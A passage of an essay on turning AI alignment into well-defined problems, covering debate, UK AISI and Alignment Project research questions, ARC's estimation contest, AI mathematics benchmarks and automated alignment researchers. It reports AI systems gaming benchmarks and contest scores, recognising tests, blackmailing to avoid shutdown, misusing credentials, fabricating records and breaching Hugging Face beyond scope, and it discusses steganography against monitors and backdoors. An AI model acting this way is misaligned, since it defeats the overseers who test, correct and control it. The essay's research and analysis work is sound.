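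Irving (2025) suggested a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Suppose the judge is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but we don't know which. We could then let Bob overrule the judge on up to that fraction. If he can overrule the judge on one number in 64, he can correct the mistake about 51. But he can instead falsely overrule the judge about 61 and defeat Alice when she truthfully claims 18 primes. She would have to make a safer claim, such as "at least 16", which survives one mistake by the judge and one false correction by Bob. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win exactly when her argument survives errors on any fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions. It is less clear what happens with realistic debaters.

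The fraction also depends on which questions we count. A judge might be wrong about only 1% of the questions people normally ask, while trained debaters steer nearly every debate towards that 1%. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ without correct answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that more expert judges with more time could give some idea of it. He also expected that developers would raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stopped making progress and then lower it slightly, so their choice would depend on how much usefulness they were willing to lose rather than on how often judges are wrong.

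## Giving well-checked problems to outsiders and machines

Anyone who knew enough complexity theory could have found the error in the 2025 theorem about debate, whatever they thought about the risks of AI. Once a question has a clear test of success, the people who pose it can accept help from solvers who don't share their reasons for asking. They don't need to trust the solvers either, because they can check the answers. For the same reason, they can give the question to a computer program.

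Without such a test, a newcomer first has to understand the thinking behind the problem. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, eregis (2025) recalls that ELK made philosophical sense but was hard to translate into experiments on current models. When ARC offered prizes for ELK, its own researchers had to judge the entries.

### Questions for other fields

UK AISI has built a research plan around attracting outsiders. Its alignment team sketches safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and looks for steps that nobody can yet support. For debate, a developer would have to show four things:

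1. Training really taught the systems to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
3. The systems will behave similarly after release.
4. Being correct most of the time is good enough for safety.

The team then tries to turn each gap into a well-defined question for an existing field. The first claim fails, for example, if a model avoids trying certain strategies during training, so that training never reinforces them. The team hopes learning theorists can help rule out this behavior, called exploration hacking. Another gap arises when many different answers would satisfy a request. If thousands of programs would do what a user asked, a model could pick one that leaves an opening for a later attack. The team wants an algorithm that makes this choice random in a way the model can't exploit.

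UK AISI thinks ten times as many theorists could work on alignment using only existing problems, since most of these problems don't depend on one another. It also admits that many problems on its list are not yet concrete enough to work on, and one commenter on the plan thought some never would be. For instance, "systematic human error" can grow to cover the whole alignment problem, which makes it too hard to formalize first and solve afterwards.

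The Alignment Project is a fund of over £27 million that pays for outside work through grants of up to £1 million, and sometimes more. Its backers include government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Goldwasser is one of its advisers. The fund's *Our priority research areas* sorts its questions by discipline, including information theory, cryptography, learning theory and cognitive science, and suggests that applicants go straight to their own.

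One question in the Alignment Project's *Information Theory and Cryptography* is about steganography, or hiding a message in innocent-looking text. Developers want to monitor the reasoning that models write out, and hidden messages would defeat this. If a model can choose between two equally natural words at each of 100 places in a report, its choices can carry 100 bits that no reader would notice. The project wants theoretical limits on how much a model can hide in natural language, and on how far countermeasures would reduce it. One countermeasure is paraphrasing the text, which would act much like the noise on Shannon's line.

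Another question is how to detect backdoors, which make a model behave differently on a particular "trigger" input. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues turned this into a game. An attacker takes a function from a known class and changes its output on a randomly chosen trigger, leaving it the same almost everywhere else. The defender receives a function and an input, and must decide whether the input is a trigger.

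The defender has a good strategy if functions of this class are easy to learn from examples. She runs the function on random inputs, which will almost certainly miss the trigger, and learns a clean copy from the results. She then checks whether the copy and the original agree on the suspicious input. The Alignment Project asks for a natural class of functions where the defender can win efficiently even though nobody can learn the functions efficiently. Such a class would show that spotting a backdoor can be easier than learning the whole function, but it would still be far from a method for large neural networks.

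The project published its research questions in August 2025, so most of the work it funds is probably unfinished. Complexity theorists' contributions to debate are still the best sign that the plan could work.

### ARC's estimation contest

According to Michael Winer's account for the Alignment Research Center, the matching sampling principle has produced a host of concrete technical problems. In May 2026 ARC turned one of them into a public contest, together with the contest platform AIcrowd. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random neural network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd scores the program on each network by

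$$\text{score} = \mathrm{MSE} \times \max\!\left(0.5, \frac{C}{B}\right),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, $C$ is the amount of computation used and $B$ is the budget. The lowest average score wins. With plain sampling, halving the number of samples doubles the squared error and leaves the score unchanged, so entrants need a better method to do well.

Entrants may use any method, and ARC encouraged them to use language models, partly to see how well the models could do on a clear metric. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) put the total prizes for the two phases at over $150,000.

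ARC strongly expected the best methods to be mechanistic and to avoid sampling entirely. But AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The organizers therefore made the networks four times wider and half as deep for Phase 2, so that methods like Wu and colleagues' could compete better. This is reasonable if the aim is to develop those methods, but it makes a mechanistic win in Phase 2 weaker evidence for ARC's general conjecture, because the organizers chose the networks with such methods in mind.

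In early October AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on fresh networks to decide the prizes, and Phase 2 was open until 17 October.

Phase 1 did produce some new knowledge. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an unofficial review that a participant wrote with the help of a language model, describes entrants building on each other's published methods. One entrant used a fixed set of 66,048 sample points, arranged in opposite pairs, and proved that, for an idealized network, no other fixed set of that size with nonnegative weights could do more than about 0.02% better. On networks with 32 layers, another team's mechanistic method had 77% less error than a version of Wu and colleagues' method, but still about eight times the error of a good sampling method.

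Most entrants did not explain their methods. An earlier post, *A technique census of Phase 1*, mentions a participant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than the participant's own, nearly all of them undocumented. Someone competing for a prize based on the score has a reason to keep a good method secret. ARC therefore offers a separate prize for the method that most improves its understanding. ARC says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code optimized by language models. It awards this prize at its own discretion, so the contest still relies partly on the kind of judgement that a score was supposed to replace.

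### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematicians have plenty of exact questions for machines, and in 2026 AI companies announced a series of answers. On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing problems, three of them posed by Paul Erdős, as Quanta Magazine reported. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

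These announcements don't show how often AI systems succeed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that people announce successes but not failures. It therefore tests AI systems on a fixed set of 68 conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he found most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. Each conjecture is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. An AI system has $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each one.

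Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Reporting only the successes would therefore have greatly understated the cost.

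Requiring proofs to be written in Lean probably lowers the scores. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May, the argument took 18 pages, but the Lean version needed 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines were needed because the argument relied on a deep theorem that was not yet in Lean's library.

In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) provides some outside confirmation. By 29 October it listed 17 of its 68 conjectures as solved, many of them in this release.

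Experts have to read any manuscript that has no Lean proof, which takes a lot of work. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research, needed thirty referees for the 39 submissions to its second round. Seven of the ten problems had at least one submission that passed. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about its attempts at an earlier set of problems, says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

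### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) tested whether AI agents can work on alignment in the same way, using ten problems with public benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of the truth |
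| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage |
| Deception | States something false under pressure despite having the right information |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support |
| Social bias | Writes differently depending on a person's demographic group |
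| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and use it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then measured what fraction of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on each of three to five benchmarks, and took the geometric mean. Suppose there were two benchmarks, and a model improved from 0.6 to 0.8 on one and from 0.5 to 0.6 on the other. It would have closed half of the first gap and a fifth of the second, for an overall score of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.32$. If it had not improved on the second, its overall score would be zero.

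For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but this check caught only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. The models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, a trade-off that a developer might not accept.

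For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. A second experiment provides stronger evidence: the agents did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 where they started from a human idea.

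The study left out ELK and scalable oversight because no benchmark can test whether a solution to them works. A person would have to judge, and Bowkis and colleagues had warned that flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's mistakes go unnoticed. The study is therefore good evidence that agents can reduce failures people already know how to measure, but it provides little evidence about the problems that worry ARC most.

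### When the statement is wrong

A solver can solve a misstated problem without doing what its author wanted. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so $0 - 1 = 0$. The statement "$(n-1)+1 = n$ for every natural number $n$" is therefore false in Lean, and a program can disprove it with $n=0$. The disproof would be valid, but nobody would learn anything about arithmetic from it.

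The proof checker for the 68 Erdős conjectures verifies that a submission proves exactly the stored statement, but it can't verify that the statement expresses Erdős's question. AI had translated 18 of the conjectures into Lean, so Bloom reviewed each of these himself. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi likewise wrote that having Lean proofs for OpenAI's August results does not guarantee that they prove what people say they prove.

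Ambiguous questions cause similar trouble. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. These nine came from seven problems, and only four of the seven were unambiguously settled. One of the other three asked about the "density" of a set, roughly the proportion of whole numbers that belong to it. For some sets, this proportion doesn't approach a single value. For example, the share of numbers up to $N$ that begin with the digit 1 keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9 as $N$ grows. Mathematicians call the higher value the upper density and the lower one the lower density. The agent proved the claim for upper density and disproved it for exact density, and the version for lower density is still open.

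Mistakes are common even when experts write the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its main collection of difficult mathematics questions. A month later Epoch AI withdrew two problems from a separate set because their answer-checking programs would not recognize correct solutions reliably enough. Another benchmark, HorizonMath, accepts an exact formula for a number if the formula matches the known value to many decimal places. Someone could pass this test by copying out the digits, so the benchmark also uses a language model to reject such entries.

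Solvers may also exploit a weak test deliberately. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of their agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent re-ran the same model to get a higher score through random variation, and one such method reached the top three on its leaderboard. In other cases, agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

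ARC had warned entrants that the tool that counted computation in its contest was easy to tamper with. According to jamesrahenry, two scores at the top of the leaderboard, both better than any published technique could explain, disappeared after Phase 1. Nobody has said publicly how the entrants got them. For Phase 2, AIcrowd banned all computation that the tool does not count.

Faults are easier to find in mathematical problems than in alignment benchmarks. A mathematician who reads a disproof that uses only $n=0$ will see what went wrong and can repair the statement. But a model that has become more honest may get the same score as one that has learned to recognize the style of an honesty test. Unseen benchmarks help to distinguish the two models if these benchmarks differ enough from the ones used in training.

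### Is formulation the scarcer skill?

If machines can solve whatever people state exactly, the hard part may become deciding what to ask. thezvi argues that the barrier is often just posing the right question, since other models managed some of Astra's results once people knew which problems to try. The cost of good problems supports this view. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* lists paying mathematicians as its main expense, because writing the problems and the programs that check them takes so much work. In Chen and colleagues' study, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. They suggest having people choose the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find.

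Other evidence, however, suggests that solvers are scarcer than well-defined problems. Bloom had 652 precisely stated open problems and picked 68 of them. In the first official run, the best AI system failed on 66. UK AISI also believes that alignment has more well-defined problems than theorists to work on them. But the number solved from Bloom's list rose to 17 within about two months, so the shortage of solvers may not last.

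Machines are also getting better at stating problems formally, as AI's translation of the 18 conjectures into Lean shows. Bloom still had to judge whether the translations were correct, but he could compare each one with a question that mathematicians already understood. There is no agreed account of honesty to check a definition against, and UK AISI still lists finding a definition among its open problems.

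## Which conditions hold for alignment

In the earlier cases, a precise statement helped most when six conditions held. The definition captured what people wanted, and independent definitions agreed with it. Researchers had an external check that could show they were wrong, easier cases to start on, and time to correct mistakes. Solutions to one problem also carried over to others. Few fields met all six conditions, and the list comes from a handful of famous examples, so a missing condition is only a reason to expect difficulty.

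### Fit

Gödel accepted a definition of "algorithm" after Turing's analysis of a clerk at work persuaded him that it covered everything a person could do by rote. No definition of alignment has won similar acceptance. Goldwasser, who helped define security for encryption, became interested in applying cryptography to alignment. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), she said of Wikipedia's phrase "aligning with human values", "I don't even know what that means", because those values seem to keep changing.

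Großmann points out that someone who knew what people value would still need to know the facts. Suppose an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. This looks harmless today, but the same help could become dangerous if a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar interaction. Whether the system should have helped therefore depends on something nobody knew at the time. AI systems may also change the values by which people judge them, whereas an encryption system doesn't change what its users mean by secrecy. For example, people who talk to AI systems every day may become more willing to let them act on their own.

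One response is to leave the difficult part out, as Shannon did with meaning. The definition "AI behaves as intended" lets developers and users supply the values, much as Shannon's theory lets the sender choose the message. But intentions can't be observed directly, so they are harder to compare with an AI's behavior than a sent message is with the received one. Großmann notes that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to cut the company's storage costs, and it deletes backups that nobody has opened for a year. The agent has followed the instruction, but the manager might never have agreed to the deletion.

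The Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs a well-defined target for its plan, a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world, though the function could be far too slow to use. Michael Winer of ARC wrote in 2026 that its researchers had recently spent very little time on this, and called it "the most neglected part of ARC's agenda". In the version he finds most plausible, an AI uses a person's current preferences to help them stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to their future judgement. The AI would have to improve the world by that future judgement without influencing the person to judge it favourably. Winer regards distinguishing such improvement from such influence as a real technical problem, and expects that ARC won't be able to test solutions for years.

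Others have tried to avoid choosing the values. Großmann discusses a proposal by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling to align AI with principles produced by a fair process. He finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but someone then has to define a fair process. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* focuses on outcomes. One of its conditions is that people can get a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligence from superintelligent AI agents, but competent people could easily disagree about whether this condition had been met.

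The fit condition therefore fails for alignment as a whole, but it holds much better for narrow parts, such as restricting an agent to a list of approved actions.

### Stability

Church, Gödel and Turing started from different ideas and arrived at the same class of functions, whereas the definitions of fairness conflicted. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the many definitions of alignment in the AI literature are not all compatible.

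To see how they can differ, suppose a developer trains a chatbot to correct users' mistakes instead of flattering them, partly by giving it better access to established facts. Jha and colleagues discuss this sort of training, and their three meanings of alignment give different assessments of it:

| What alignment means | Does the training help? |
|---|---|
| The system does what its developers intend | Yes, if they wanted accurate answers |
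| The system does not worsen harmful social trends | Unclear. Fewer users may end up with false beliefs, but developers gain power to override what users think |
| The system does not work towards harmful goals such as a takeover | Possibly not. A better-informed model may also understand its own situation better, which could help it to evade oversight |

Even two definitions that are logically equivalent can come apart in practice. Let $D(a)$ mean that the AI takes action $a$, and $W(a)$ that its developers want it to. "Everything it does is wanted" and "it does nothing unwanted" are then

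$$\forall a\,(D(a) \to W(a)) \quad\text{and}\quad \forall a\,(\lnot W(a) \to \lnot D(a)),$$

which are the same claim. But people can test only some actions, and the two wordings suggest different tests. Someone who uses the first might check whether the model solves mathematics problems. Someone who uses the second has to look for all the ways it could go wrong, which nobody can list. Jha and colleagues give OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini as an example of gains on mathematics that came with more false statements than an earlier model had made.

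Jha and colleagues accept that the definitions recommend the same work in some cases. Filtering training data, for example, may help to prevent both social harms and a takeover without making the system much worse at its tasks. But they argue that the differences still matter to an auditor, who has to decide whether to test a system for demographic bias or for the ability to copy itself to other computers. They also argue that part of the disagreement is factual. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who don't work on preventing one presumably think it unlikely. Evidence could therefore bring the definitions closer together, but for now they still differ.

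### An external check

Other laboratories could test the claims for turbo codes by simulation, without understanding why the codes worked. In his 2023 interview with Filan, Aaronson said that scientific progress generally needs either a clear mathematical theory or experiments and data. Either one provides an external check that can show researchers they are wrong. Quantum computing had a clear theory for decades before it had interesting experiments, while deep learning has had plenty of data and almost no theory. String theorists have had neither, and have made progress partly by isolating pieces that they could define exactly. Aaronson thought that alignment researchers had also worked for decades with neither, until language models gave them something to test.

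Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, describes how the company measures its progress in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). An AI agent receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model being tested can prevent only by harming people, and tries to get that model to misbehave. Another AI model judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models released that May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Leike calls the method very imperfect, but he found the same trend in fixed tests and in users' impressions.

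A language model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, whereas watching a comet doesn't change how it moves. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model showed such recognition in about 13% of tests and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity linked to this recognition, misbehaviour increased in some cases, but the model remained at least as well aligned as earlier ones. So the model's alignment had improved, but by less than the tests indicated.

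Other experiments disagree about the size of the effect. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that in joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models misbehaved more once researchers removed their awareness of being tested. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on freely downloadable reasoning models in which adding or deleting remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on their answers. A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. Großmann describes an experiment in which models trained on texts about how safety tests work refused harmful requests more often on those tests.

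Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. In November 2026 two OpenAI researchers compared how often six models heeded warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts where they correctly guessed the test's purpose, but in only 23% of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for such an instruction. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but the result suggests that developers can't correct their scores by simply assuming that models behave better when watched.

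OpenAI could discover this error because it had records of real use. Nobody has such records for a rare and catastrophic behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model recognized the tests so often. The problem also seems to be getting worse, as OpenAI has found that each generation of models is better at detecting tests, so a scenario that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

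Alignment has only a partial external check, because tests are still much better at finding failures than at ruling them out. Infobae reports that OpenAI's automated auditors caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. Each such case refutes the claim that the model always behaves well, as a counterexample refutes a conjecture.

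### Theory or experiment first

Researchers disagree about whether a partial check will be enough. Leike thinks the field can probably make a lot of progress through experiment. Early in 2025 he was nervous, because models trained heavily by reinforcement learning were cheating on programming tests and lying, and most would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. A few simple changes to training then reduced blackmail and similar behaviour to essentially zero, starting with Sonnet 4.5.

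Leike also thinks that researchers don't have to align a superintelligence themselves if they can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They could understand the model's work because it is in their own field, and the model could then work on aligning a superintelligence. He expects this model to emerge through many small improvements, which would let developers adapt their safeguards along the way.

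Aaronson made the case for theory in his October 2025 talk. He called recent progress in alignment "almost entirely empirical" and described the fear that empirical methods will stop working when people face a superintelligence. Any model that a reputable company releases will already have said the right things in testing, but people need to know whether it will keep acting on them in situations unlike any in its training. Theorists have hardly any theorems about that. Winer likewise wants to use the algorithm a model has learned to work out how often the model would do something catastrophic, without waiting for an example.

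Leike and Aaronson both acknowledge weaknesses in their positions. Leike writes that alignment researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can understand what their models write. His team made little progress in 2025 on overseeing difficult tasks without clear right answers, and doesn't know why. Aaronson says after a few years he has no systematic answer to what theorists can contribute, only a collection of problems where theory has helped or might help.

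Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, takes a position between them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that current models are pretty well aligned but that researchers have met only the easy versions of the problems, in which they can see what went wrong. In early 2024, he estimated the chance that each of three threats would be catastrophic. He has since lowered his estimate for one of them, that a model becomes misaligned just from learning to predict text, from 5–10% to 1–5%. The threat that worries him most, at 20–25% in 2024, comes from training models on long tasks such as running a business, which could reward them for seeking power and hiding it. Developers have not yet done much of this training, so today's good results are weak evidence about that threat.

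For such cases Hubinger recommends "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw. Because the researchers know what the flaw is, they can check whether a method detects or removes it. They could then experiment on problems that people can't yet check in ordinary models, as long as the artificial flaws resemble the natural ones.

He agrees with Leike's plan for an automated researcher, but doubts that it removes the need for people to work on the hard problems now. Making that researcher trustworthy might require solving some of them. A reader of Leike's post added that human science corrects itself partly because different people make different mistakes. Copies of one model might all make the same mistake and so fail to catch it.

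The earlier cases give some support to each side. Engineers built deep learning by experiment, and an image classifier from 2012 did not adapt to the person measuring it. Cryptographers needed definitions because their opponents adapted to every repair. If models keep getting better at recognizing tests, alignment will become more like cryptography, and experiments alone will be less convincing.

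### Footholds

Hamming found an exact solution for one artificial channel when hardly any efficient codes existed. Alignment also has problems that people can solve now, such as making estimates for random networks and proving theorems about debate.

Aaronson's method for watermarking AI-generated text is another. When a language model writes, it gives each possible next word $i$ a probability $p_i$ and picks one at random. His method uses a secret key to compute a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for each word, which looks random to anyone without the key, and picks the word with the largest value of

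$$r_i^{1/p_i}.$$

The model still picks each word with probability $p_i$, so the writing is no worse. But the chosen words tend to have high numbers. When two words are equally likely, the chosen word's number averages $2/3$. Over 1,000 such choices, someone with the key would find an average close to 0.67, compared with about 0.5 in text the model did not write. A student could still remove the watermark by having the model write in French and translating the result. Aaronson regards watermarking the ideas themselves as an open problem, and nobody has settled how to define such a watermark.

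Another example is the off-switch game, in which a robot decides whether to let a person switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth $-10$. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 2. If it lets the person decide, and the person knows which case holds, the expected value is 6. A robot certain of its plan would gain nothing by letting the person decide. The game is very simple, but it gives an exact reason for building systems that stay uncertain about what people want.

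Researchers have also looked for limits. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, defines alignment as agreement between a human, Alice, and a robot, Rob. A function $f$ gives every possible state of a task a value from 0 to 1. Alice and Rob start with different beliefs about which state they are in and exchange messages, each of which can rule out some states. They are aligned if, after $T$ messages,

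$$\Pr\Big[\,\big|\mathbb{E}_A[f \mid \Pi_A^T] - \mathbb{E}_R[f \mid \Pi_R^T]\big| \le \varepsilon\,\Big] > 1-\delta,$$

where $\Pi_A^T$ and $\Pi_R^T$ are the states that each still considers possible. In other words, their estimates of the value are very likely to be within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

For a task with $D$ possible states, Nayebi proves that

$$T = O\!\left(D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\right)$$

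messages are enough. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. If ten yes-or-no facts describe the state, $D$ is only 1,024, but with a hundred facts it is about $10^{30}$. The first term comes from allowing Alice and Rob to start with different beliefs. Aaronson had shown earlier that two agents with the same initial beliefs need only $O(1/(\delta\varepsilon^2))$ messages, however many states there are. For $M$ tasks and $N$ agents, Nayebi's bound grows to

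$$O\!\left(MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\right).$$

These are upper bounds, so they don't rule out a faster method. Nayebi also gives a lower bound and concludes from it that nothing can remove the overhead of having exponentially many tasks or agents.

He assumes that Alice and Rob are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, want to cooperate and know how much each of them knows at the start. He argues that this is a best case, so anything inefficient there should be worse in practice. He finds that agents with limited computing power and noisy messages can still reach agreement, but take exponentially longer.

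The argument depends on its definition of alignment, which counts Alice and Rob as aligned even if they agree on the wrong value. A real system might also be safe without agreeing with anyone about most states, for instance because it keeps within simple limits. Nayebi himself looks for conditions that avoid very large numbers of states. His bounds are therefore useful evidence about one route to alignment, but they don't show that alignment in general is infeasible.

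Of the six conditions, this is the one that alignment meets most clearly.

### Transfer

Karp's reductions meant that a fast algorithm for any one of his 21 problems would solve them all. Nobody has proved anything similar for alignment. Nayebi shows that debate and several other proposals are special cases of his agreement problem, but his general method takes too many messages to solve them all in practice.

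Experiments show that training a model on one behaviour can affect others. Hubinger reports that models that learned to cheat on their training tasks also became misaligned in other ways. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model on invented documents about an AI with a particular set of flaws. When they then trained the model to show some of those flaws, it developed the others too. Good qualities might spread in the same way, so Hubinger suggests describing many of them to a model and then training only those that are easiest to check. This is still a hope, and the automated researchers' methods did not generalize when developed using only one benchmark.

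Winer hopes for a broader kind of transfer. He thinks ARC's idea of anomaly detection, if anyone could make it work, would fix both deceptive models and models that exploit flaws in their scoring.

A solution for one AI system may not transfer to a group of them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Großmann quotes one agent that had recognized the attack as outside the intended scope but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". He also cites a study in which organizations of AI agents achieved their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned. He argues that even perfectly aligned systems could cause harm together through competition and feedback between them. The condition that solutions transfer holds only in part, and researchers have to test for it each time.

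### Time to revise

Coding theorists took 45 years to get from Shannon's theorem to turbo codes. Cryptographers strengthened the security game within ten years of first defining it, but some websites were still vulnerable to a related attack in 2017. These delays were tolerable because a poor code wastes power, and a broken cipher can do serious harm but people can still replace it.

Alignment researchers expect to have much less time. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes AI capabilities as growing exponentially, possibly faster as AI begins to help with its own development. It also describes models as becoming better aligned, but not fast enough for the higher stakes. Leike thinks AI may soon improve much faster as companies automate their research, leaving little time to work out how to align a superintelligence.

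The number of years may matter less, though, than how many rounds of failure and correction people get before a failure they can't recover from, since revision has become faster too. The three sets of Claude models that Leike compares came out within about six months. While developing Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that one set of training data was making the model much more aware of being tested, and removed it. The final model was less aware of being tested and better aligned.

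People can recover from failures that they notice and that do limited damage. The blackmail in tests led to better training, and investigators could study the Hugging Face attack afterwards. Rare failures are harder to handle. A system that fails once in ten million tasks would still fail 100 times a day if people gave it a billion tasks a day, and one of those failures might be very serious. If AI gradually changes what people value, there may be no single event to investigate.

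The worst case is a system that hides its aims until people can no longer stop it. In 2023 Aaronson expected deception to develop gradually, with many clumsy attempts before a successful one. His example was a GPT model that, when asked to write a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, named the crucial condition "not five". Gradual development would give people a chance to learn from early failures, but Aaronson agreed that the problem sounds impossible if the change is sudden. Hubinger wants to prepare for a stage at which developers can't tell whether a model is aligned and have to get its training right the first time.

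People could also try to gain more time. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has written that political will for international coordination, along with large investments in safety, could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to stop AI development until someone solves alignment. Großmann objects that this treats alignment as something people can solve once and for all, when both the systems and their surroundings will keep changing. If he is right, the opportunity to keep revising matters even more.

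| Condition | Case behind it | Does it hold for alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | Turing's analysis of a clerk | No, except for narrow parts of the problem |
| Stability | Three matching definitions of an algorithm | No, although some work serves several definitions |
| External check | Simulations of turbo codes | Partly. Tests reveal failures but can't rule them out |
| Footholds | Hamming's code | Yes |
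| Transfer | Reductions between NP-complete problems | Partly. Some trained behaviour spreads, but there are no reductions |
| Time to revise | Repeated changes to security definitions | Partly. It holds for failures that people notice and survive |
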